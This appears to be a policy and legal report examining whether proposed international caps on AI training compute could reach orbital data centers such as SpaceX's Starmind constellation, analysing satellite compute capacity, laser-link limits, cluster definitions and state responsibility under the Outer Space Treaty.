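# State responsibility and registration of space objects as a way to apply AI compute caps in orbit

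## What is planned in orbit, and what would a compute cap limit?

Companies in the United States and China have started to put AI computers on satellites. Meanwhile, several groups of researchers have drafted agreements under which states would limit the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. If states signed such an agreement, would the limit also apply to chips in orbit? A data center on the ground is in a country whose police and courts can reach it, but a satellite passes over dozens of countries in a day and is in none of them. Which law governs the satellite depends on treaties that states wrote in the 1960s and 1970s, with rockets and nuclear weapons in mind, and on the licences that governments issue under their own laws.

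In this report, an orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips and sell or use their computing power. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation that a developer may use to train an AI model. No international cap is in force, so what one would cover depends on a rule that states would still have to write. Orbital data centers are closer to being built, as the United States licensed the first large constellation of them on 25 November 2026.

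### Starmind

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio use, granted the licence to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the satellites "orbital compute modules", CBS News reported in *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*. SpaceX had applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC (2026) opened the application to public comment a few days later. The project is now called Starmind. Responding to objectors in March, SpaceX wrote in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it wanted the system to meet demand for AI computing, with sunlight for power and radiators for cooling.

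According to New Atlas, in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite spans 70 to 75 meters unfolded. A rack of radiation-hardened computing modules sits in the middle. On one side, a solar array generates up to 250 kilowatts at peak. On the other, liquid runs through 110 square meters of radiators, kept edge-on to the Sun so they shed heat into space. Some satellites will fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator, and others in near-polar orbits that keep them in sunlight almost all the time. The licence allows altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers. SpaceX's application, Bloomberg (2026) reported, asked for altitudes up to 2,000 kilometers and included laser links between the satellites. SpaceX's existing Starlink network would carry data to and from the ground.

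Musk has shown a design for the first model, AI1, with a computing payload of 120 kilowatts, which is only part of the satellite's total power, according to Tom's Hardware in *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A million of these satellites, the licence's ceiling, would draw 120 gigawatts for computing, but that is a poor forecast of what SpaceX will build.

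The FCC requires SpaceX to have its first satellite working by 25 November 2033 or lose the authorization. SpaceX must then deploy a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 2040, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites*. (Her text has 2028 for the halfway mark, which must be a misprint, since half the satellites cannot be up before the first tenth.) To meet these deadlines, SpaceX would have to launch about 130,000 satellites a year between 2035 and 2038, and 250,000 a year in the last two years.

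SpaceX plans to start long before 2033. According to Moon, Musk has named 2027 as the year of the first launches. In its stock-market listing documents, filed in May 2026, the company expected to begin "as early as 2028", CBS News reported. The 2028 date deserves more weight because investors can sue over misstatements in a listing document, but it is the earliest start the company expected.

The FCC received more than 1,500 public comments. Amazon's satellite business Kuiper, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all petitioned against the plan, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*. They worried about collisions, about dead satellites that fail to come down safely, and about the night sky. Amazon also complained that SpaceX had given too little detail on its satellites and its launch schedule. What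 the satellites would compute was not among the objections that these reports describe. (The legal basis of the licence, and whether the FCC could have attached a condition on computing, belong with the other national licences.)

### The other projects

Starmind has rivals, all of them much smaller so far. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to the FCC for its own orbital data-center constellation, and the application was still pending when SpaceX's was approved, according to Bloomberg. Google's Project Suncatcher put a test satellite into orbit in October 2026 with four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and 1,000 watts of solar power. The startup Starcloud has flown one spacecraft and aims to launch a second in 2027. Intel proposed a two-tier system of data-center satellites in August. China launched the first twelve satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation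 in May 2025 and another computing satellite, Supercomputing-1, in September 2026.

The hardware in orbit is therefore at test scale. The AI1 payload would use 120 times the power that Suncatcher's test satellite can collect. Whether any of these systems could train a large model, which is harder than running a finished one, is a separate engineering question. It already matters for the law that the operators are based in at least two countries, including the two that lead the world in AI.

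### What a compute cap limits

To train an AI model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one multiplication or addition. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

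Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, performs 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at half precision (FP16). Ten thousand H100s perform about 10^19 a second. They would take 28 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP at full speed, or three and a half days at a third of full speed, which is closer to real conditions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to AI systems smarter than people, makes the fullest case for limiting compute as a way to limit what models can do. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that progress in AI has come from two sources, more chips and better algorithms. Chips are easier to control because they are expensive and specialized, and a frontier model takes thousands of them.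 Inspectors can also count them, which is not possible with the ideas behind better algorithms.

The supply chain also helps. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority that watches these few companies can follow each new chip from the factory to the building that houses it, and chips bound for orbit come from the same factories.

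Computation is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They also expect better algorithms and data to yield more capable models from the same amount of computation, so they would also restrict some AI research and let the parties change the limits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a limit has to keep falling to cover the same danger, ever smaller groups of chips can break it, and more actors can afford them. Better hardware has the same effect, as do training methods that need little communication between chips, because they let scattered machines, such as the satellites in a constellation, do the work of one large data center.

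Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for limiting compute, four of which set numbers. Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one ten times as high in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), propose limits a thousand times as high as Scher's. Three of the four add a lower tier at which training needs a licence or is monitored. Three also consider computing speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

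| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on speed | Time in which 10,000 H100s at full speed reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for later training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 | 3.2 years |
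| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 | 3.2 years |

An H100-equivalent is computing speed equal to one H100, so Miotti's speed ban falls at about 10,000 of them and Aguirre's at about 100,000.

Scher and colleagues use estimates that two models released in 2025, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both figures are above the strictest limit and below the next one. A ban at 10^27 would allow runs two hundred times as large as either, so it would affect only the largest projects. A ban at 10^24 would forbid new runs of a size that several companies have already exceeded. The choice between them depends on how close one thinks the danger is. Scher and colleagues think it is close but cannot say where it begins, so they argue for erring on the low side.

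Scher and colleagues would forbid any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so that a small hidden cluster could do little harm before somebody noticed it. This limit is consistent with the other thresholds. At full speed, 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would need a week to reach the monitoring tier of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

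A limit on total FLOP applies to a training run, wherever the chips are, and a run can spread over many machines and more than one country. A limit on speed applies to a collection of hardware, so someone must decide whether one collection means a single satellite or ten thousand satellites that exchange data by laser. On the ground, the building usually defines the collection. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty problems. In orbit those problems arise early, because an inspector must first establish whose satellite it is.

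### No cap is in force

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Their plan depends on a coalition that the United States and China would lead, so a cap would most naturally begin in the talks between those two governments.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments said in nearly identical texts that they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced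 models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). According to the Chinese account, Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

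None of these commitments covers the amount of computation used in a training run, and Trump's declaration rules out a cap for as long as he holds to it. The channel and the exchange on testing could still help later, because two governments that already report incidents to each other would have less to build if they ever wanted to verify a limit. The presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

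The United States unilaterally restricts China's access to computing. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, including chips in data centers abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet. An orbital data center would also rent out its computing over the internet.

### The space treaties

Five UN treaties already deal with space, and two of them matter most for a compute cap.

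The Outer Space Treaty, signed on 27 January 1967 and in force since 10 October of that year, sets the basic rules. Every state may use space, no state may claim territory there, and nobody may put nuclear weapons in orbit. Each state is responsible for what its private companies do in space, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The Registration Convention requires its parties to enter the objects they launch in a national register and report them to the UN, with details of each object's orbit. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1974, it opened for signature in 1975, and it took effect in 1976. Before then, the UN had kept a list of launches since 1962, but states reported to it voluntarily.

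The other three treaties need less attention. The Rescue Agreement of 1968 requires states to help astronauts in distress and to return them, along with any space object that comes down in another country. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes states pay for damage their space objects cause. The Moon Agreement of 1979 covers the Moon and other bodies in the solar system, so it does not apply to data centers in Earth orbit.

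The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs counts the parties to the space treaties each year, most recently as of 1 January 2026 (*Status of International Agreements relating to Activities in Outer Space*). According to Wikipedia, the Outer Space Treaty had 118 parties that month (*Outer Space Treaty*) and the Registration Convention had 78 (*Registration Convention*). At least forty states have therefore accepted the Outer Space Treaty's general rules without the Registration Convention's duty to register. The United States and China are party to both. The Outer Space Treaty is still gaining parties, since the Secure World Foundation (2025), which studies space policy, counted 116 in 2025. It also found that 18 members of the UN's committee for outer space had not joined the treaty.

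A state that has not joined a treaty is a non-party, and the treaty does not bind it. For a state that has joined, the duty to register depends on one further term, the launching state. Article I of the Registration Convention defines it in four ways. A state is a launching state of a space object

- if it launches the object;
- if it procures the launch, for instance by buying one from another country for its own satellite;
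- if the launch takes place from its territory;
- if the launch takes place from its facility, such as a platform at sea.

One satellite can have several launching states. If one government buys a launch from a second, whose rocket takes off from a base in a third country, all three are launching states. The Registration Convention leaves them to agree on which of them will register the satellite and become its state of registry. Only a launching state may register it. The United States is a launching state for any Starmind satellite that lifts off from Texas or Florida, because the launch takes place on its territory, regardless of who owns the satellite or rents its chips.

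## Could satellites carry out a training run large enough to break a cap?

One large satellite could break the strictest proposed cap in a few weeks. The loosest caps are a thousand times higher. To break one of those in a reasonable time, an operator would need a few hundred satellites working on the same model, and the links between today's satellites are too slow for that.

### How long one satellite would need

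A run reaches a cap in the following time, where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice:

time = cap / (H100-equivalents × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × utilization)

Scher and colleagues allow 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. By the formula, that much hardware would take 7.3 days at full use to reach 10^22 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days, but they assume training in FP8 at a utilization of one half. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits instead of the 16 of FP16, which makes it less precise but doubles an H100's speed. On an H100, the higher speed and lower utilization cancel out. Switching to FP8 doesn't let a developer perform more operations under the cap, because the draft counts each FP8 operation as a full FLOP.

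The two methods no longer give the same result for newer chips, which are much faster in coarse formats. SpaceX will build its first Starmind satellite around an "optimized" version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, according to Nvidia (2026). The NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips that work as one computer. Nvidia rates the version for ground data centers at 288 × 10^15 FLOP a second in FP16, which is 291 H100-equivalents. The rack is more than four times as fast in FP8, and half of that speed equals 637 H100-equivalents.

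| Cap on one training run | One satellite, FP16 at full speed | One satellite, FP8 at half speed | Satellites needed to finish in 100 days, if linking them cost no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 days | 18 days | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 years | 6 months | about 2 to 4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 110 years | 50 years | about 180 to 400 |

A satellite with 500 H100-equivalents of compute, a round number between the two ratings, running at full use would take 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and 64 years to perform 10^27.

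The satellite may be slower than the ground rack. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists a computing payload of 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. On the ground, Nvidia fits 40,000 of the same chips into a 100-megawatt data center, or 180 kilowatts for every 72 chips, presumably including cooling and other equipment. Even at two-thirds of the rack's FP16 speed, the satellite would reach 10^24 FLOP in two months.

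No single satellite could reach the loosest cap, 10^27 FLOP. SpaceX designs its Starmind satellites to last five years, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX reveals how its Starmind orbital data centers will look* (2026), and in that time one could perform at most about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of that cap. The true total would be lower because chips break and nobody can replace them in orbit. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the AI strategy research group Forethought, uses that record to estimate that an orbital data center would lose 38% of its computing power over five years.

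Under the strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, an operator could break a cap without training a model from scratch. The proposal limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already released the weights of many powerful models for anyone to download. A single satellite would reach that limit in two to four days. Its rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, which is enough for a model with a trillion weights, since such a model takes up 2 terabytes in FP16 and a few times that during training.

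The cost would not deter a determined developer either. Each satellite weighs up to 4,000 kilograms, according to Mediasat, so launching one would cost up to about $6 million at the current price of about $1,500 a kilogram that Forethought uses. Computing hardware would add about $3 million for 120 kilowatts, based on Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion a gigawatt. The solar panels, radiators and the rest of the satellite would cost extra. A cap at 10^24 therefore has to cover every satellite that carries a modern rack.

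A single satellite could not reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP in the five years it is meant to last. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is a factor of 243 over five years. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP when the satellite launches would take about 4 × 10^24 when it retires, which the satellite could do in two and a half to five and a half months. If the trend holds and the cap does not fall with it, a single satellite could eventually train a model as capable as those the cap once kept out of reach.

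### Why satellites are hard to link

The 72 chips inside a single satellite exchange data over wires, but a run on several satellites has to send that data between them by laser. In the usual method, each chip uses a different batch of training data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The chips then average their results so that they all continue with the same model. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

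For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of updates in FP16 is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and each satellite has to send at least that much in every round. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second (Gbps), each exchange takes 160 seconds. If the chips compute for ten seconds between exchanges, they work only 6% of the time, and a 100-day run takes more than four and a half years. They work 38% of the time at 1 terabit a second (Tbps) and 86% at 10 Tbps.

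According to Forethought, today's commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 Gbps over thousands of kilometers, far too little to train a large model across satellites. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly its satellites within about a kilometer of each other. Forethought reports that each pair of laser terminals may be able to carry 1 to 2 Tbps at that distance, if the satellites can hold a tight formation and keep their beams on target.

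SpaceX has since described a plan for faster connections. Michael Nicolls, who runs its Starlink and AI work, told a space congress in October that about ten satellites would form a computing cluster with about 10 Tbps inside it, according to *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN. It is unclear whether each satellite gets 10 Tbps or the ten share it. Either way, the planned bandwidth is well below that of hardware on the ground, where each Vera Rubin rack has network ports for about 130 Tbps in each direction.

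If the links between satellites added no delay, ten satellites could reach 10^24 FLOP in two to four days and 10^25 in 18 to 40 days. Reaching 10^27 would still take them at least five years, which is their design life. An operator who wanted to break the loosest cap would have to link many such groups.

Distance between satellites adds a delay that faster links cannot remove. In *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) studied how satellites could share the work of running a trained model. In one arrangement, one satellite processes the user's question and sends the intermediate results to another, which generates the answer. The data crosses once, so the satellites can be 1,000 kilometers apart if the link is fast enough. In another, two satellites split the work within each layer of the model and exchange data at every layer for each piece of text.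 With 94 layers and satellites 100 kilometers apart, the signals' travel time alone adds 63 milliseconds per piece, which limits the output to about 16 pieces a second. Troch and colleagues conclude that satellites sharing layers have to be within about a kilometer of each other.

Training should follow a similar pattern. Satellites that split a layer between them would need to fly in close formation, while satellites that only average their updates could be far apart, since 1,000 kilometers adds about 3 milliseconds to an exchange that takes seconds. The obstacle to averaging is the amount of data, which developers can reduce by exchanging updates less often. In the example above, satellites that averaged once every hundred rounds would keep their chips busy 86% of the time over the 100 Gbps link. However, the copies of the model may drift apart between exchanges and produce a worse result.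 How rarely satellites can exchange updates when training the largest models matters a great deal for a loose cap, because infrequent exchanges would let ordinary laser links support a run large enough to break it.

*Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI on satellites in low orbit, covers two ways to train models using satellites. In federated learning, each satellite trains its own copy of the model on its own data and sends updates only occasionally. In split learning, the satellite computes some of the model's layers and a ground station computes the others. Both methods address shortages of power, memory and steady connections, which the survey treats as the main difficulty for training on satellites.

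Starcloud, the startup that has flown an Nvidia H100, wants to avoid laser links between computers. According to Forethought, Starcloud's long-term design has a central spine with docking ports, to which rockets would deliver computing modules of about 40 megawatts each. The modules would connect physically, like racks in a building. If each module held as many Rubin chips per megawatt as Nvidia plans for data centers on the ground, it would have 16,000 chips and could reach 10^27 FLOP in three to six months. Forethought notes that nobody has tried to assemble anything like this in space.

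Starcloud's next satellites are much more modest. The company has ordered more than 50 Starlink laser terminals for more than 25 satellites, with links of up to 25 Gbps, according to Converge Digest's *Starcloud taps SpaceX Starlink laser links for orbital data centers*. Starcloud wants to start with forecasting weather, detecting wildfires and analyzing Earth images, and to do training later.

### When enough hardware could be in orbit

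Forethought expects early orbital data centers to run trained models, because each user's request is independent and a single satellite can answer it. The first examples fit that expectation. China's Three-Body constellation has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit, and SpaceX is designing Starmind for the same kind of work, according to Notebookcheck.

But there are also reasons to train in orbit. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that general computing for users on Earth pays only if, among other things, the work exchanges little data with the ground relative to the energy it uses. Training meets that condition, since the operator sends up a dataset and brings down one file of weights. Forethought adds that the weights are much harder to steal if a company trains its model in orbit and never sends them down.

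Forethought thinks orbital data centers are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. Its forecast depends on how soon Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, becomes cheap and reusable. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts of orbital computing are launched during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are operating by the end of 2030. According to ETN, Musk plans to launch the first Starmind satellites in the third quarter of 2027, with large-scale production in 2028 and 2029. Forethought thinks his dates are usually too early.

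For a cap, however, the absolute amount of computing in orbit matters rather than its share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues make the same argument about chips on the ground, where they say the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips and not their proportion. The 180 to 400 satellites that could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would draw only 22 to 48 megawatts for computing, about 1% of the capacity launched in the slow scenario. If the links improve, orbital computing could be large enough to break the loosest cap while remaining a negligible part of the industry.

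### Is a constellation one cluster or many?

Besides the 16 H100-equivalents, the draft agreement sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the memory of an unmonitored cluster, and it says which chips belong together. Chips count as one set

- if they are in the same place;
- if the links between the separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbps;
- if somebody has networked them to work on the same job.

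A single Starmind satellite is over the limit regardless of how it connects to other satellites. Its rack has 16 times the permitted memory and 18 or 40 times the permitted speed, depending on the definition used. The draft defines the H100-equivalent both by FP16 speed and by a measure that gives credit for lower-precision formats. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for Rubin chips, so the drafters would have to choose one. Starcloud's first satellite, with one H100, is far below the limit, and Google's test satellite, with four chips and 1,000 watts, almost certainly is too.

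The speed of the links between small satellites can determine whether they count as one set. Two satellites joined by one of Starcloud's 25 Gbps lasers are at the 25 Gbps threshold but not over it, while three in a chain have 50 Gbps between them and count as one set. An operator could slow the links to stay under 25 Gbps, but satellites that work on the same job count as one set at any speed. To apply that rule, an inspector has to know what the satellites are computing.

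Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbps because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Ordinary communication lasers in orbit already exceed it. Every Starmind satellite will connect to the Starlink network by laser, so on a literal reading the whole constellation is one cluster, which might also include other companies' satellites that use the same network.

Whether the constellation counts as one cluster or many hardly matters for the draft agreement, which covers each Starmind satellite anyway. It matters a great deal for proposals that ban clusters above a certain speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second, a limit SpaceX would break with its 35th satellite if the constellation is one cluster. If each satellite is its own cluster, SpaceX could launch the full million without breaking the ban, although every satellite would need a licence.

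Drafters could instead treat each of SpaceX's planned ten-satellite groups as a cluster. Each group would perform about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is below the speeds that both Miotti and Aguirre would ban but above those at which they would require a licence. Unlike a building, a group has no fixed boundary, because an operator can form a larger one by pointing the lasers at different satellites. The rule would therefore have to limit how many satellites can link up, not only how many are linked on a given day.

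## Which state answers for a private satellite?

A compute cap would be an agreement between states, but the party most likely to break it in orbit is a company. In most fields of international law, a state is not responsible for a private firm's conduct unless the firm acted on its behalf. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, makes states responsible for private activities in space, although lawyers disagree about how far that responsibility goes and which state bears it.

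### What Article VI requires

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. States are also responsible for ensuring that these activities comply with the treaty. The treaty text published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, doesn't mention computing, but Article III requires states to follow international law in space.

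Article VI also requires private operators' activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A licence at launch is therefore not enough, because the duty to supervise lasts as long as the activity does. This matters more for a data center than for most satellites, because a data center may answer users' questions one week and train a model the next, while a television satellite does much the same thing throughout its life.

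Under the article's final rule, international organizations share responsibility with their members that are party to the treaty. If several treaty parties ran an orbital data center through a joint organization, they would all be responsible for it.

The treaty does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate State". The word "national" appears only in the opening sentence of Article VI, while the rule on authorization covers private activities in general. In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), law professor Jack Wright Nelson considers whether the drafters chose this wording deliberately or were careless. Carelessness is plausible, since Article VI uses "international organization" where Article XIII uses "international intergovernmental organizations", with no apparent difference in meaning. But the two superpowers may have been content with a text that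 each could read in its own way.

### A Soviet and American compromise

The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. The disagreement had little practical effect at the time. As the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk recounts in *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011), only a handful of governments could afford to go to space, and even the United States set up its satellite communications through Comsat, a government-directed monopoly. But the dispute threatened to hold up the whole body of space law, so the two sides agreed that companies could go to space as long as some state answered for them, a compromise von der Dunk calls "private activity but public responsibility".

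The UN General Assembly adopted this compromise on 13 December 1963, in its Declaration of Legal Principles on the use of outer space. Assembly declarations do not bind states as treaties do, but four years later the Outer Space Treaty copied the relevant principle almost word for word, with one important change. The declaration required "the State concerned" to authorize and supervise private activities, which von der Dunk takes to mean the state responsible for them, or one of the responsible states if there are several. The treaty instead refers to "the appropriate State", and lawyers have argued ever since about which state that is.

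The treaty's negotiators spent little time on Article VI. Nelson quotes a 1967 account by Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, two NASA lawyers who followed the talks. The article came almost unchanged from the Soviet draft, and the American draft had no equivalent. The US delegate asked only that "non-governmental bodies corporate" become "non-governmental entities". The Soviet delegate agreed, and the debate on private activities ended there.

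Two Soviet lawyers, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, later explained that their side thought it had won a rule making each state wholly responsible toward other countries for its private companies in space. Whether to allow those companies, they wrote, remained the state's internal affair. In *Interpretation as Creation* (2025), Charles Stotler, who directs a center for air and space law at the University of Mississippi, points out the irony that, if the two lawyers were right, the treaty turned every private American space venture into a government enterprise for the purposes of international responsibility.

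### Are a company's acts the state's own?

The general rules work differently. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its obligations. The conduct of its ministries, courts and armed forces counts, and so does the conduct of bodies its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A private company's conduct normally counts only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

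A state can still be at fault when a private company does harm. If a factory poisons a river that flows into the next country, the poisoning is the factory's act, but the government may have breached its own duty to take reasonable care to prevent it, known as due diligence. Special rules that states have agreed for a particular field override the International Law Commission's articles, so it matters whether Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is one of them.

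Most space lawyers think private space activities count as the state's own, following Bin Cheng, whose reasoning Stotler reconstructs. Treaties often oblige states to ensure that private parties comply, and such clauses normally create a duty of care. Article VI has such a clause, about "assuring" conformity, but the word "and" joins it to a separate statement that states are responsible for national activities. Cheng, who called Article VI "almost revolutionary", concluded that the separate statement must add something, so private activities themselves count as the state's. He also argued that "national activities" must cover more than the general rules already treat as state conduct, because otherwise the clause would be superfluous. In his view, a state is responsible for any space activity that it has the legal power to control, unless another state has a stronger connection to that activity.

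Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, made the main case against Cheng in a 2010 book. He applied the rules for interpreting treaties in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from a text's ordinary meaning and context. He took "national activities" to mean the activities of the nation, because Article II forbids "national appropriation" of space, where "national" refers to acts of the state, and Article IX distinguishes activities planned by a state from those planned by "its nationals". He also thought states were unlikely to have radically changed the law of responsibility in a treaty of basic principles, with hardly any discussion. On this reading, the general rules of state responsibility decide when a private act counts as the state's. The state still has to authorize and supervise private companies, and would normally meet that duty by taking reasonable care.

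Schmeichel's argument from silence is weak. The two superpowers had reached their compromise over private companies by 1963, so they had little left to discuss when they wrote the treaty. His textual argument is harder to answer, but Article IX can support either side. Von der Dunk describes a group of experts who read the article's reference to "nationals" as a sign that "national activities" means the activities of a country's nationals, including its companies.

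Stotler finds both readings legally sound and thinks state practice favors Cheng's. The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1979, repeats Article VI and refers to private entities under a state's "jurisdiction". New Zealand requires permits for some launches abroad, and Canada's law on remote-sensing satellites may reach Canadians anywhere in the world. This evidence shows only that states think they must license private activities over a wide area, which they would also have to do on Schmeichel's reading, and not that a government accepts a company's violation as its own.

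### What the dispute means for an unlawful training run

Suppose states agree to a cap of 10^24 FLOP that covers satellites. A company tells its regulator that its satellite is answering users' questions, but uses it to train a model. The satellite exceeds the cap within a few weeks.

On Cheng's reading, the licensing state breaks its obligation as soon as the company carries out a run above the cap, even if the regulator did its job well and the company deceived it. Other states would have to prove only that the run took place and which state answers for it. On Schmeichel's reading, they would also have to prove that the government failed in its own duties, for example because its regulator never asked for the satellite's logs. A state that inspected carefully but missed a clever deception would not have broken the cap, though it would have to act once it found out.

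Nelson thinks the two readings would usually lead to similar results. A state may not authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and a state that fails to notice a violation can be accused of failing to supervise. His example is an arms manufacturer that tests weapons on the Moon, which the treaty prohibits. He adds that authorizing or supervising a company might itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state.

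This last step is doubtful under the general rules, because a state does not direct or control everything it licenses. The example is also an easier case than a training run, because a weapons test on the Moon is hard to overlook, while a satellite that trains a model may look much like one that serves users from the outside. When a violation is easy to hide, it matters a great deal whether the state must guarantee compliance or only take care to prevent violations.

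A narrower argument by Steven Bartz would leave a larger gap in the treaty's coverage. According to Nelson's summary, Bartz's *Reframe* (2025) points out that the duty to assure conformity with the treaty applies only to "national activities". If that term covers only the state's own activities, governments must still authorize and supervise private companies, but purely private activities may not have to conform to the treaty. Companies now carry out most launches, so the treaty's substantive rules would apply to a shrinking share of space activity. Bartz's *In the Heavens as It Is on Earth* (2026) argues that American federalism could help the United States supervise these private activities.

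Cheng's reading has risks too. According to Stotler, fear of responsibility makes governments slow to license new kinds of space activity, and the US State Department's legal adviser alluded to this concern in 2016. Such caution might be welcome for a compute cap. But the legal scholar M. J. Durkee points out that if a company's acts count as the state's, they may also count as state practice, which shapes how lawyers interpret treaties and can create customary law. If companies openly trained very large models in orbit for years and their governments did not object, those governments might find it harder to argue later that the law forbids it. Stotler thinks states should worry about companies influencing the law in this way, and that they may come to prefer Schmeichel's reading as a result.

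States drafting a cap agreement could avoid the dispute by stating that a run on any satellite a party has licensed counts as that party's own run, or by specifying the care the party must take.

### Which state is the appropriate one?

There is little doubt that the United States would answer for Starmind, because SpaceX is an American company with an American licence and can launch from American soil. The answer is much less clear when a satellite has ties to several countries. For example, a company from Country A might buy a launch from Country B, which launches the satellite from its own territory and registers it, and then control the satellite from a ground station in Country C.

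| Test | Appropriate state in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's nationality | A | A company may have its seat, headquarters and shareholders in different countries |
| Launch | B, and perhaps A as the buyer of the launch | The answer stays the same after the satellite is sold |
| Place of control | C | An operator can move its control room or use several |
| Registry | B | Only a launching state can register the satellite |

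Von der Dunk describes three schools of thought on which private activities count as national. One looks at nationality alone. Another looks at the launch, so that a state would be responsible for the same satellites for whose damage it must pay. Von der Dunk objects that Article VI concerns activities, and a satellite's activities continue long after its launch. If a company bought a satellite already in orbit and its home state had no part in the launch, a launching state that no longer had any say would be responsible for what the company did with the satellite, instead of the home state.

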